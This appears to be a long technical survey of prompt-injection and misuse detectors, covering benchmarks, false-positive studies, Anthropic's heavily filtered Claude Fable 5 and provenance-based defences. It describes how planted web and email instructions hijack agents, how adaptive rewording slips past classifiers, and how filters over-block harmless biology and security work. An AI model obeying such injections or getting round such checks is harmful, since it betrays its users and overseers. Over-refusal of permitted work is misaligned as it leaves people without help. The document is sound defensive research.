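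When Akinrele and Gowda added hand-written flags for attack phrases to the word statistics, macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, and the detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 23% to 1%. The flags presumably fired on the benign prompts, which would mean that the classifier's earlier performance had not come from the obvious attack words. They too attribute the better results of word statistics to regularities in the dataset. The poor results for embeddings are easier to believe, since a harmless prompt on the same topic as an attack should have a similar embedding.

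The same doubt applies to the result that favours embeddings, because all the attacks in the first unfamiliar test came from HarmBench and all the benign prompts came from Alpaca. Qualifire is the fairest of the three comparisons because its attacks and benign prompts come from the same benchmark. Embeddings are only slightly ahead on it, by 0.72 to 0.67, and neither detector is much use at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, an alarm from the embedding detector would multiply the odds of an attack by about six. If 100 in every million messages were attacks, about one alarm in 1,600 would be real.

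ProtectAI v2, which Akinrele and Gowda tested without retraining, also matched the leaders on Qualifire, with a macro-F1 of 0.72. On the test with NotInject, it scored 0.45 and caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding hand-written rules about structural features, such as fake system markers, improved RoBERTa only slightly on most tests.

A stricter protocol is to train a detector on several datasets and test it on another, leaving out each dataset in turn. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this protocol to detectors that read a model's activations. Classifiers on the raw activations reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for classifiers on features that a second network had extracted from them. Leaving out whole datasets prevents a detector from scoring well by learning quirks of the test dataset, but the attacks and benign prompts in that dataset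 may still differ in style, which could inflate the score.

### The same web page with and without an attack

Matched pairs address this problem more directly. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair share a topic, layout and source and differ only in whether an injection is present. Most of the injections came from real sites that a browser agent run by the search company Perplexity had visited. The researchers kept each injection unchanged and rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy.

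They gave sixteen models a written detection policy and 18,350 test pages, half of which contained an attack. They also trained their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 other pairs of attacked and clean pages. It is a small language model of 0.8 billion parameters that outputs a single score, so in practice it works like a fine-tuned encoder. Its training penalised wrong verdicts and any pair in which the attacked page did not score higher than the clean one by a set margin. At run time it scores a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and takes the highest score, so the rest of a long page does not dilute the effect of one planted sentence.

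The results below are for pages in HTML, the code a browser receives. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy, F1 and false-positive rates.

| Detector | Accuracy | Attacks detected | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3% | 98% | 1.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (answered pages only) | 92.1% | 90% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.1% | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.3% | 98% | 21.0% |
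| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.0% | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 99% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.7% | 77% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 11% | 1.4% |

Most of the strong models catch nearly every injection but also raise false alarms. If one page in 1,000 carried an injection, about 7% of BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms would be real, compared with less than 1% of GPT-6 Astra's. Fable 5.1 also refused to judge 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones. A system has to treat a refusal as either a flag or a pass, and counting refusals as flags raises Fable's false-positive rate to 24%.

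BrowseSafe-Guard cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the frontier models cost between $18.95 and $180.61. It took 213 milliseconds for a page in HTML and 81 for the same page in Markdown, a simpler text format. Chen and colleagues found it substantially faster than the frontier models. But its accuracy depended on the format. On Markdown, it flagged 7.4% of clean pages. A stricter threshold reduced this to 0.9% but also lowered the detection rate to about 84%. A developer should therefore test a detector on pages in the format that the agent will read.

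BrowseSafe-Guard's lead may come partly from its training, which used pages from the same collection as the test, while the sixteen models had only a written policy to go by. A detector could also learn to spot an injection by its different style, because a language model rewrote the page in each pair but not the injection. The collection also leaves out attacks that current models don't recognise, because a page from a real site was included only if GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cast at least four of their six votes for an injection. All the detection rates are therefore probably too high for real traffic.

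Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker adapts. They put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and let a program revise each injection up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour. The detector blocked 95% of the original injections. The revised attacks still succeeded on 84% of tasks, compared with 94% without the detector, and nearly all the successful ones had passed the detector unflagged. The difference was larger after eight attempts, when attacks had succeeded on 60% of tasks with the detector and 79% without it. So the detector makes an attacker work longer, but rewording can still defeat a classifier that reads for meaning. The agent also completed fewer tasks on clean pages with the detector, 91% instead of 98%.

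A model that recognises an injection when asked to look for one may still follow it in the middle of a task, so a separate detector may still be needed. Chen and colleagues tested fifteen models both as classifiers and as agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection as an agent, the same model had flagged that injection when asked to classify the page.

### The six test items against four designs

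PIGuard's verdict on the password confirmation is a test result. The other entries below are expectations based on the results above. Each detector processes one message or document at a time.

| Item | Right result | Embeddings | Fine-tuned encoder | Judge | Activations (AlignTree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock override | Flag | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Uncertain |
| Reworded override | Flag | Flagged if close to a known attack | Probably flagged | Probably flagged | Uncertain |
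| Researcher's question | Pass | Probably flagged | Depends on training data | Probably passed | Probably passed |
| Emailed instruction | Flag | Probably missed | Depends on training data | Flagged if told it is an email | Probably missed |
| Password confirmation | Pass | Uncertain | Flagged by PIGuard | Probably passed | Probably passed |
| Slow conversation | Flag | Missed | Missed | Missed | Probably missed |

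A semantic classifier should help most with the reworded override. The researcher's question remains difficult for embeddings because it is also about an override. An encoder can learn to allow it if the training data contain enough similar harmless prompts, but many detectors have learned trigger words instead.

The judge has an advantage with the emailed instruction, mainly because a developer can tell it that the text came from a stranger's email and that the user asked only for a delivery date. The other designs, as usually trained, receive only the text. All four designs miss the slow conversation as long as they see one message at a time. Activations could in principle carry traces of earlier turns, since the protected model reads the whole conversation, but AlignTree was trained on single prompts.

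### Which design to choose

A fine-tuned encoder is usually the best choice for screening every message or page, provided the developer can collect a few thousand labelled examples from the application's own traffic. The harmless examples matter as much as the attacks, and some of them should be copies of the attack documents with the attack removed. A ready-made encoder saves this work but can fail badly on text unlike its training data, as Liu's results on tool outputs show. Scores can also vary widely by chance, so it's worth training several times before trusting one. On the test with NotInject, DeBERTa's detection rate at 5% false positives averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 37 points across the three splits.

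Embeddings with logistic regression suit a developer who has only a few hundred examples or no graphics processor. Akinrele and Gowda could rerun all their experiments on a laptop in about 40 minutes once the models and data were in place. Given the results on Qualifire, such a detector should rank messages for review or flag them, but not block them on its own.

A judge makes sense where few items need checking and a mistake would be serious, or where a new application has no labelled data yet. Judging a million pages would cost at least $18,950 at the prices above. If the judge checked only the pages that BrowseSafe-Guard flags, the roughly 13,500 false alarms in a million pages would cost between $256 and $2,440, and the real attacks would add a little more. The judge could clear many of the false alarms, but it could not recover attacks that BrowseSafe-Guard missed.

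A classifier trained on the model's activations suits a developer who hosts the model and worries mainly about users asking for forbidden content. Detecting planted instructions would require training it on examples of them, because AlignTree's labels cover only harmful and harmless requests. The developer also has to retrain the classifier for each new version of the protected model, since the activations will be different.

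## Letting legitimate discussion of attacks and evaluations through

The researcher's question from the six test items remains hard for any design because it contains a real attack phrase but asks for nothing forbidden. Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. A driver who shouts "stop" uses the word, while a teacher who says that "stop" has four letters mentions it.

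A workable test for a detector is that the writer is using the phrase if a helpful answer would obey it, and only mentioning it if a helpful answer would explain or classify it. A security analyst who pastes in a suspicious email and asks what it would make an assistant do is mentioning the instruction inside, and so is a test author who wants help sorting a file of override attempts by type.

But suppose the test author then sends those overrides to her own chatbot to see whether it resists them. She is now using them exactly as an attacker would, so even a perfect classifier couldn't tell the two apart from the text alone. The difference is that she has permission, which depends on her account rather than her wording. A better classifier can therefore help people who discuss attacks, but it can't do much for people who run authorised tests.

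Attackers can put their instructions in quotation marks too, so a detector has to judge the request around the quoted text.

Many harmless messages don't mention an attack but share a word with one, as when a programmer asks whether he can ignore a compiler warning. Detectors get these messages wrong too, although such messages should be easy to classify, and most of the published evidence is about them.

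### How a classifier learns the phrase instead of the intent

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until it makes few errors on labelled examples. The classifier can therefore learn any feature that separates the labels, even one unrelated to why a text is an attack.

Suppose the word "ignore" appears in 4,700 of the 15,666 attacks in a training set and 60 of the 61,089 harmless texts (the set sizes are real, but the word counts are invented). If a rule flags every text containing the word, 98.7% of the texts it flags are attacks. Its 60 false alarms make up less than 0.1% of the training set, so training hardly penalises the rule. On a service where 100 messages in a million are attacks, and the word appears in each class at the same rate as in the training set, the rule flags about 30 attacks and 980 harmless messages per million. Only 3% of its alarms are real.

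Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the condition for such shortcuts as

*I*(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*)

where φ(*x*) is a surface feature of the prompt *x*, such as a word or its position, *z* is the label, and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. Taken literally this can't hold if the labels are correct, since the intent then determines the label completely and no surface feature could reveal more. The sensible reading is that the surface feature is much easier to learn. The cure they propose for future work follows from this: put harmless examples that look like attacks into the training data, so that the shortcut starts to cost something.

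### NotInject and the detectors of 2024

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built the NotInject test set to measure how far detectors rely on trigger words. They ranked the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts by frequency, and computed for each word *w*

Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*_b(*w*) − *R*_m(*w*)

where *R*_b is its rank among the harmless prompts and *R*_m its rank among the attacks. The most frequent word has rank 1, so a large difference picks out words that are common in attacks and rare elsewhere. GPT-4o-mini and three reviewers with security expertise pruned the list to 113 words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two and three of the words, and people checked the results.

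The table converts the published accuracies into the shares of prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
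| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Prompt Guard let through three of the 339 prompts in NotInject. But it also flagged nearly three quarters of ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words can explain only part of its errors. Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flags anything scores 100%, and Li and Liu's description of accuracy below 60% as close to random guessing isn't helpful. Llama Guard 3 scores nearly 100% but misses 72% of attacks.

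NotInject is also an easier test than its name suggests. Its prompts use attack vocabulary in everyday senses, as in "Can I ignore this warning". They aren't supposed to contain injections, so the set is a weak test of how a detector handles someone who quotes a complete override phrase to discuss it. A detector that passes NotInject could still block the researcher's question.

### Deleting the trigger words

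A high false-positive rate on NotInject doesn't prove that the trigger words caused it. Li and colleagues' most quoted result is that trigger words raise false refusals by up to 50 percentage points, but they got this figure by comparing NotInject's 113 three-trigger prompts with ordinary harmless prompts from two other collections. The two groups of prompts could also differ in topic, length or style.

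A cleaner test in the same paper deletes the trigger words from the 113 prompts and runs the detectors again.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Three-trigger prompts flagged | Same prompts, triggers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

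For ProtectAI v2, deleting the trigger words removes 30 of the 40 points that separate the two prompt sets, so it seems to react to the words themselves. For Lakera Guard, deleting them removes only 11 of 49 points. The rest of that gap comes from something else about the prompts, but it is included in the headline figure as an effect of the trigger words. Deepset flagged only one fewer of the 113 prompts after the deletion. It flags most harmless text whatever the vocabulary, so a list of trigger words won't help its developers much.

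The deletion test is imperfect too, because removing three words from a sentence can break it, and a detector might flag the broken sentence for that reason alone. The triggers' true effect would then be larger than the table shows. The natural control is to insert a harmless technical term instead of a trigger. Li and colleagues planned this control and write that it didn't raise refusals, but their tables include no figures for it.

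The two papers also report conflicting results for Lakera Guard, a commercial service. A rate of 12.4% on all of NotInject means 42 false alarms. Even if all 42 were on the three-trigger prompts, the false alarm rate on those prompts would be 37%, well below 58.5%. Either the service changed between the two tests or the researchers set it up differently.

Li and colleagues also report that defended models refuse a second harmless task up to 90% of the time. These are language models that developers had retrained to keep instructions apart from data, not separate detectors. One of them, a Llama 3 model retrained with a method called StruQ, gave no usable answer to 6% of first exam questions and 90% of second ones. However, the prompt printed for Llama puts the second question in a separate input field, and StruQ trains models not to follow instructions in that field. Leaving the second question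 unanswered therefore looks more like the result of that training than bias.

The result for Mistral is harder to explain away, because its printed prompt has both questions inside the instruction. A version retrained with a similar method, SecAlign, was recorded as refusing 1% of first questions and 90% of second ones. But "refusal" here means that the researchers could extract no answer in the expected format, so a model that answered the first question and stopped would count as refusing the second.

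### Why newer guards score near zero

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran eight guard models on NotInject, and most did far better than the detectors above. Of the 339 prompts, ShieldGemma and the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard flagged none, Llama Guard 3 flagged one, NemoGuard two, Llama Guard 4 three, and Qwen3Guard and WildGuard five each. Granite Guardian flagged the most, at 20, and its false alarms rose from two on prompts with one trigger word to twelve on prompts with three.

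These models look for harmful content, not injections, and all but LLaDA-Guard date from 2024 and 2025, so their results don't show two years of progress. Requests for weapons or hate speech don't typically contain "ignore" or "override", so a guard trained to detect such requests is unlikely to have learned those words as triggers. Lek and colleagues didn't measure how many injections the guards catch, but the 28% for Llama Guard 3 suggests they may catch few.

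Content guards also have trigger words. A better test for them is PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of these prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard 20%, the smaller of two Granite Guardian models 72%, and Llama Guard 3 5%. Lek and colleagues also gave the guards prompts a piece at a time and tracked the scores. In one harmless example, several guards' scores changed abruptly at the words "credit card details", and moving those words elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the verdict.

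LLaDA-Guard attacks this problem through its scoring rule. An ordinary guard reads a text *x* and predicts a label. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and estimates how well it could reconstruct them if the text were unsafe and if it were safe:

*s* = log *p*(*x* | unsafe) − log *p*(*x* | safe)

It flags the text if *s* is above zero. Because every word contributes to both terms, one alarming phrase should count for less. This seems to work in part, since LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, about half of WildGuard's rate. Lek and colleagues didn't run the same network on NotInject with an ordinary verdict, so it is unclear how much of its perfect score there is due to the scoring rule.

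### Claude Fable 5

The best-documented recent case of over-blocking involves misuse classifiers, which mainly look for dangerous topics and jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier fires, a less capable model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

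Whether a 5% flag rate is low depends on how many sessions should be flagged. Suppose one session in 100 contained something Anthropic had good reason to stop, which seems a generous guess, and the classifiers caught every one. If they flagged 5% of all sessions, four out of five flagged sessions would still be harmless.

Users complained within a day. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force, who said that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a journalist's question, "What is protein?", triggered a downgrade, though the same question later got a normal answer. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic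 Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* lists bug reports, including one from somebody editing the résumé of an application security architect. These are anecdotes from annoyed users, so they show that such errors happened but not how often.

AI researchers had a different complaint. Anthropic had planned to degrade Fable's answers to requests about frontier model development without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a forum post, argues that the line between such development and much safety and alignment research is extremely blurry, and that Anthropic's classifiers had a history of firing too often. Anthropic dropped the plan the next day and promised a visible switch to Opus 4.8 instead. Willison quotes its explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one can have a narrower target and cause few false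 positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff".

A hidden filter gives attackers no feedback, so they have less to adapt to, but it also prevents harmless users from noticing and reporting its errors. A researcher measuring the model's abilities may unknowingly publish figures that the filter has lowered.

### Was Fable reacting to keywords?

Several outsiders concluded that Fable's classifiers react to the mere mention of a subject. The most systematic attempt to check this is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated test with no named author. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam benchmark to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and Opus answered them all.

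| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. According to the test's author, the filter doesn't appear to distinguish mentions of biological concepts from research biology.

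That describes the behaviour well enough, but it doesn't show that the classifier misread anything. Anthropic states in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked", so a classifier built to do that should block questions about giraffes. The computer security questions are also evidence against keyword matching, since all 15 got through even though they were presumably full of security vocabulary. With so few questions, that result is still compatible with a true blocking rate of up to about 20%. The *'hello'* report includes a user whose session was flagged when his only input was a greeting, which no keyword can explain.

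A classifier can block a harmless biology student for at least two reasons. It may have learned the wrong feature, or it may be correctly applying rules that are too broad. The developer needs to know which, because more training examples won't fix a rule that forbids the whole subject.

Anthropic explains why its classifiers block so broadly in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It sets them to block some requests that it knows are probably benign, calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is partly meant to catch jailbreaks. As an invented example, suppose every harmful request scores at least 0.9 when plainly worded, and a clever disguise can lower a score by at most 0.3. A threshold of 0.6 then catches every harmful request, but it also blocks harmless requests that score between 0.6 and 0.9. Nobody can guarantee such a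 limit on disguises for a semantic classifier, though a wider margin should still make the attacker's job harder.

The same announcement describes how a single bypass led Anthropic to widen the margin. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but conceded that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It also said that weaker models such as Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. If so, programmers now get more false alarms because Anthropic closed a gap that had exposed very little. But Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, because the government had just restricted its model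 over the researchers' report.

### Teaching the detector with harmless counterexamples

The direct remedy for a learned trigger word is to add harmless training examples that contain it. Li and Liu found these words by training a detector in the normal way, then feeding it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged was a learned trigger. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless texts using random combinations of these tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with these texts added to the training data. They named the new detector InjecGuard and later renamed it PIGuard.

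| Training | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 25% | 21% | 70% |
| Plus 435 attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets | 36% | 19% | 76% |
| Plus 1,000 counterexamples, training continued | 32% | 18% | 75% |
| Plus 1,000 counterexamples, training restarted | 13% | 14% | 77% |

In the second row, adding a few hundred attacks raised the detection rate by six points and the false-positive rate on NotInject by eleven. A developer who keeps adding only missed attacks to the training data will probably make the detector flag more legitimate discussion of attacks. The counterexamples reversed the rise in false positives, but only when the detector was retrained from scratch; continuing the earlier training achieved little. An older method of suppressing shortcuts reduced false positives about as much but lowered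 the detection rate by ten points.

Li and Liu call their method free because it doesn't use a dataset built specially to reduce over-blocking. The finished detector still flags one ordinary harmless prompt in seven, which is far too many for a filter that blocks prompts. The evaluation is also circular, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the counterexamples and the NotInject prompts from the same instructions, with the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words. The detector may have learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's harmless sentences as well as harmless sentences in general. PIGuard's score of 1.00 for "Password updated" suggests that its training doesn't carry over to every kind of text, and false positives on tool outputs need their own test data.

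Harmless training examples that discuss attacks should quote whole attack phrases, not just use their vocabulary. Ideally, each phrase would appear in two messages, one that tries to get the model to obey it and one that asks for an explanation of it. The classifier then can't rely on the phrase and has to use the surrounding request to tell the messages apart. Attackers may copy the style of the harmless messages, so some of the attacks in the training data should also be disguised as research questions.

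Anthropic did something comparable for biology in August. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, spelled out harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic reported no detection rate before or after the change and said only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The drop could therefore come mostly from the classifier distinguishing harmful from harmless requests more accurately, or partly from a looser standard. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so professional biologists gained much less than students and doctors.

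### What should happen to a flagged message

A developer who can't lower the false-positive rate can still lower the price of each false positive. Let *P* be the probability that a flagged message is an attack, *H* the harm that blocking it would prevent, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless message. Blocking is worthwhile if *PH* > (1 − *P*)*C*, or

*H*/*C* > (1 − *P*)/*P*

At 15% precision, a block is justified only if preventing an attack is worth nearly six times as much as sparing a harmless user. At 0.9%, it must be worth about 110 times as much. If *H* is help with a biological weapon, even the 110-fold condition is easy to meet, which is roughly Anthropic's argument for its broad filter. If *H* is a shop's support bot saying something silly, a block is hard to justify, and the developer should look for a response with a smaller *C*.

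| Response | Effect on a harmless user | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Gets no answer | Gets no answer, but learns that the detector fired |
| Send to a weaker model | Gets a poorer answer | Gets only what the weaker model can do |
| Ask about the purpose | Loses a minute | Can lie |
| Withhold tools or demand confirmation | Gets an answer but has to approve actions | Can't trigger an action unnoticed |
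| Log only | Notices nothing | Succeeds unless the model refuses |

Rerouting questions to a less capable model suits forbidden knowledge because the danger grows with the model's ability. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable, which must be true for most questions. The benefit disappears if the software around the model doesn't support rerouting. In the 120-question test, run through Anthropic's command-line programming tool, a flag produced an error message and no answer from Opus. The author warns that one such error can halt a larger job that depends on the answer.

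Rerouting to a weaker model makes much less sense for prompt injection. The weaker model may be easier to hijack, and an agent that follows a planted instruction does damage through its tools rather than its knowledge. The equivalent mild response is to take away the tools. If an analyst pastes in a malicious email and needs it explained, a model that can't send messages or open files can do that at little risk, even if it briefly follows the email's instructions.

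Asking users about their purpose is easy, but the answer is just more unverified text from the same person. It can reasonably change what the model offers, such as a general explanation of why overrides work instead of a list of new ones, but it shouldn't switch off the detector. Logging doesn't interrupt the user, and it gives the developer real false positives to train on, but it reduces privacy. Anthropic, for example, now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and partly to find harmless requests that its classifiers wrongly flagged.

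Better classifiers make all of these choices easier. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 falls back to a weaker model on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 does. Opus 5 uses a probe on the model's activations to screen every request, and the requests it flags get a second check, so a false alarm from the probe need not affect the user.

### Verified access

None of this helps with the test author who attacks her own chatbot. Her messages are attacks, so a detector that allowed them based on their wording would also allow the same messages from anyone else. To make an exception for her, the developer has to know who sent them.

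Anthropic lifts some of its safeguards for people it has vetted. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity blocks, and Anthropic first released it to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals in that field models with more permissive biology safeguards. A small company can do the same more simply by exempting named test accounts on a copy of its chatbot that holds no customer data.

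Verifying users is slow and favours people with an institution behind them. A student or independent researcher may do legitimate work but have nobody to vouch for it. Identity is also hard to check. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 on June 12, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody until July 1. Verified accounts are also more attractive to steal, because whoever controls them faces weaker filters.

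The exemption should cover only what the verified person writes. An analyst's credentials are a good reason to answer her questions about malicious emails, but they don't give the emails in her inbox any authority over her assistant. The detector should check her incoming mail as strictly as anyone else's. This requires the application to record which text she typed and which text a stranger sent her.

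## Tracking where an instruction came from

To treat an analyst's own questions differently from the emails in her inbox, a system has to track where each instruction came from and check whether its author has the right to give it. The detectors described so far check whether a text looks like an attack. For the emailed instruction among the six test items, only the check on the author gives a clear answer, because the same words could be a proper request from the user.

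The application attaches a source label to each piece of text as it arrives, recording who supplied the text and their assigned trust level. The application can attach this label without judging the content. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) point out in *Origin Is All You Need* that an application already has the information to distinguish text from the system prompt, the model's earlier answers, the user and outside documents. A stranger can claim to be the user in an email, but the application still labels the text as coming from an email.

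A source label only has an effect if something uses it. A developer can pass the label to a detector, train the model to follow it, or enforce rules based on it with ordinary code outside the model.

### Labels as an input to a detector

The simplest way to use the source label is to set a different detection threshold for each source. Users often give an assistant instructions, but database results rarely contain them, so a developer might flag an instruction in a database result at a lower score. Microsoft's two separate detectors, for user messages and for documents, are a coarse version of this. A classifier can also take the label as an extra input and learn what is normal for each source. Both methods still rely on a score that can be wrong, even though the source is known.

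Training on source labels could also teach a detector to rely on the label instead of the text. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that screen the tool outputs an agent reads and found that a classifier could nearly pass the standard test without using the model's activations. Using only position in the conversation and text lengths, it reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 to 0.98. Similarly, if nearly all the attacks in the training data come from tool outputs and nearly all the harmless texts come from users, a detector can score well by flagging every tool output, including the password confirmation.

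The remedy is again to train on harmless counterexamples. Kale and Vishwanath added copies of the attack conversations with the injection removed, and harmless text formatted like an injection. Across six open models, this cut false alarms from 41–80% to 4–27% on conversations without an injection, and from 92–98% to 3–16% on the harmless text formatted like one. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the detection rate depended on the model and the threshold. A developer who adds source labels to a detector should therefore collect harmless examples from every source.

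### Models that learn to rank sources

The label can also go to the protected model. An instruction hierarchy ranks sources to determine which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues trained models on such a ranking in 2024. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the models learned to follow lower-ranking requests that were compatible with higher-ranking ones and to ignore those that conflicted. A later training set, IH-Challenge, provides reinforcement learning tasks whose answers a program can check, and new adversarial examples are added during training.

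IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, ranks the system prompt first, then the user, the conversation history and tool outputs. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites IHEval results in which performance dropped sharply when these sources conflicted, and stating the ranking in the prompt helped little. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), IHEval's tool tasks supply ready-made tool calls and results. This makes them easier than real agent work, because the model never has to choose a tool and deal with the consequences.

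StruQ and SecAlign train models to distinguish instructions from data. StruQ puts the two in separate fields of the prompt and trains the model to ignore any instruction in the data field. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that ignores a planted instruction over the one that obeys it. The application enforces the separation into fields, but training doesn't guarantee that the model will respect it. Training can also make the model ignore instructions it should follow, as the unanswered second exam questions suggested.

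Zhang and colleagues changed the network as well as the training. In their provenance-aware transformer, the application gives every token one of four labels, which they call rings: 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the model's own earlier text, 2 for the user and other permitted content, and 3 for untrusted content. The model adds a learned list of numbers for the ring to the token's usual representation. It also uses the rings in attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones. The score that determines how much token *i* draws from token *j* becomes

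*a*(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

The first term is the ordinary score, which depends on the tokens' content, and the second depends only on their rings. Before the final stage of training, the researchers set *B* to a large negative number wherever a token in the model's answer or the user's text attends to a ring 3 token, and to zero everywhere else. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so a *B* of −5 (an invented value) would multiply the weight of an untrusted token by *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.007, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

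Training then adjusts *B* along with the rest of the network, so the strength of the barrier is learned. An attacker can't change a token's ring, but the barrier reduces the flow of information without blocking it entirely. Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "physical-level separation".

They retrained each model on 105,000 ordinary examples to adapt it to the new components, then on 60,200 examples, 40% of which contained an injection. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models without the components. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B. SEP comes from the same benchmark as the training attacks, and the other three tests are unfamiliar.

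| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| SecAlign | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning without source labels | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance-aware transformer | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement with this model. DataSentinel's percentages imply that it contains only 58 attacks, so the true success rate could be about 5% even though none succeeded. The results for Mistral 7B are stronger evidence that the labels help. The fine-tuned model still followed 17.8% of the PI-Attack injections, while the provenance-aware one followed 0.03%. The labels also helped against attacks that a program had optimised with full access to the Llama model's weights. One kind of these attacks succeeded 19.7% of the time against the fine-tuned model and 1.6% of the time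 against the provenance-aware one.

These results are hard to apply to real documents because of how the researchers labelled their data. In their dataset, the document has ring 2 and only the planted sentence has ring 3. A real application couldn't do this without already knowing which sentence was the attack. It would have to put a whole email in ring 3, where Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their model suppresses legitimate content as thoroughly as attacks. Such an assistant would be safe from instructions in the email but might not be able to read it. The outside tests probably used similar labels, because a model can't classify a text that is almost entirely suppressed.

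Their measure of usefulness would miss this problem because it involves no tools or retrieved documents. It compares each new model's answers to 805 general questions from AlpacaEval with the original model's answers. The new Llama model won 49% of the comparisons, close to parity, and the new Mistral model won 43%.

### The label rule

Information-flow control moves enforcement out of the model. Ordinary code carries the labels through every step of a task and checks them before any action that matters. It follows one main rule, which is that a result is only as trusted as its least trusted input:

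trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input *n*))

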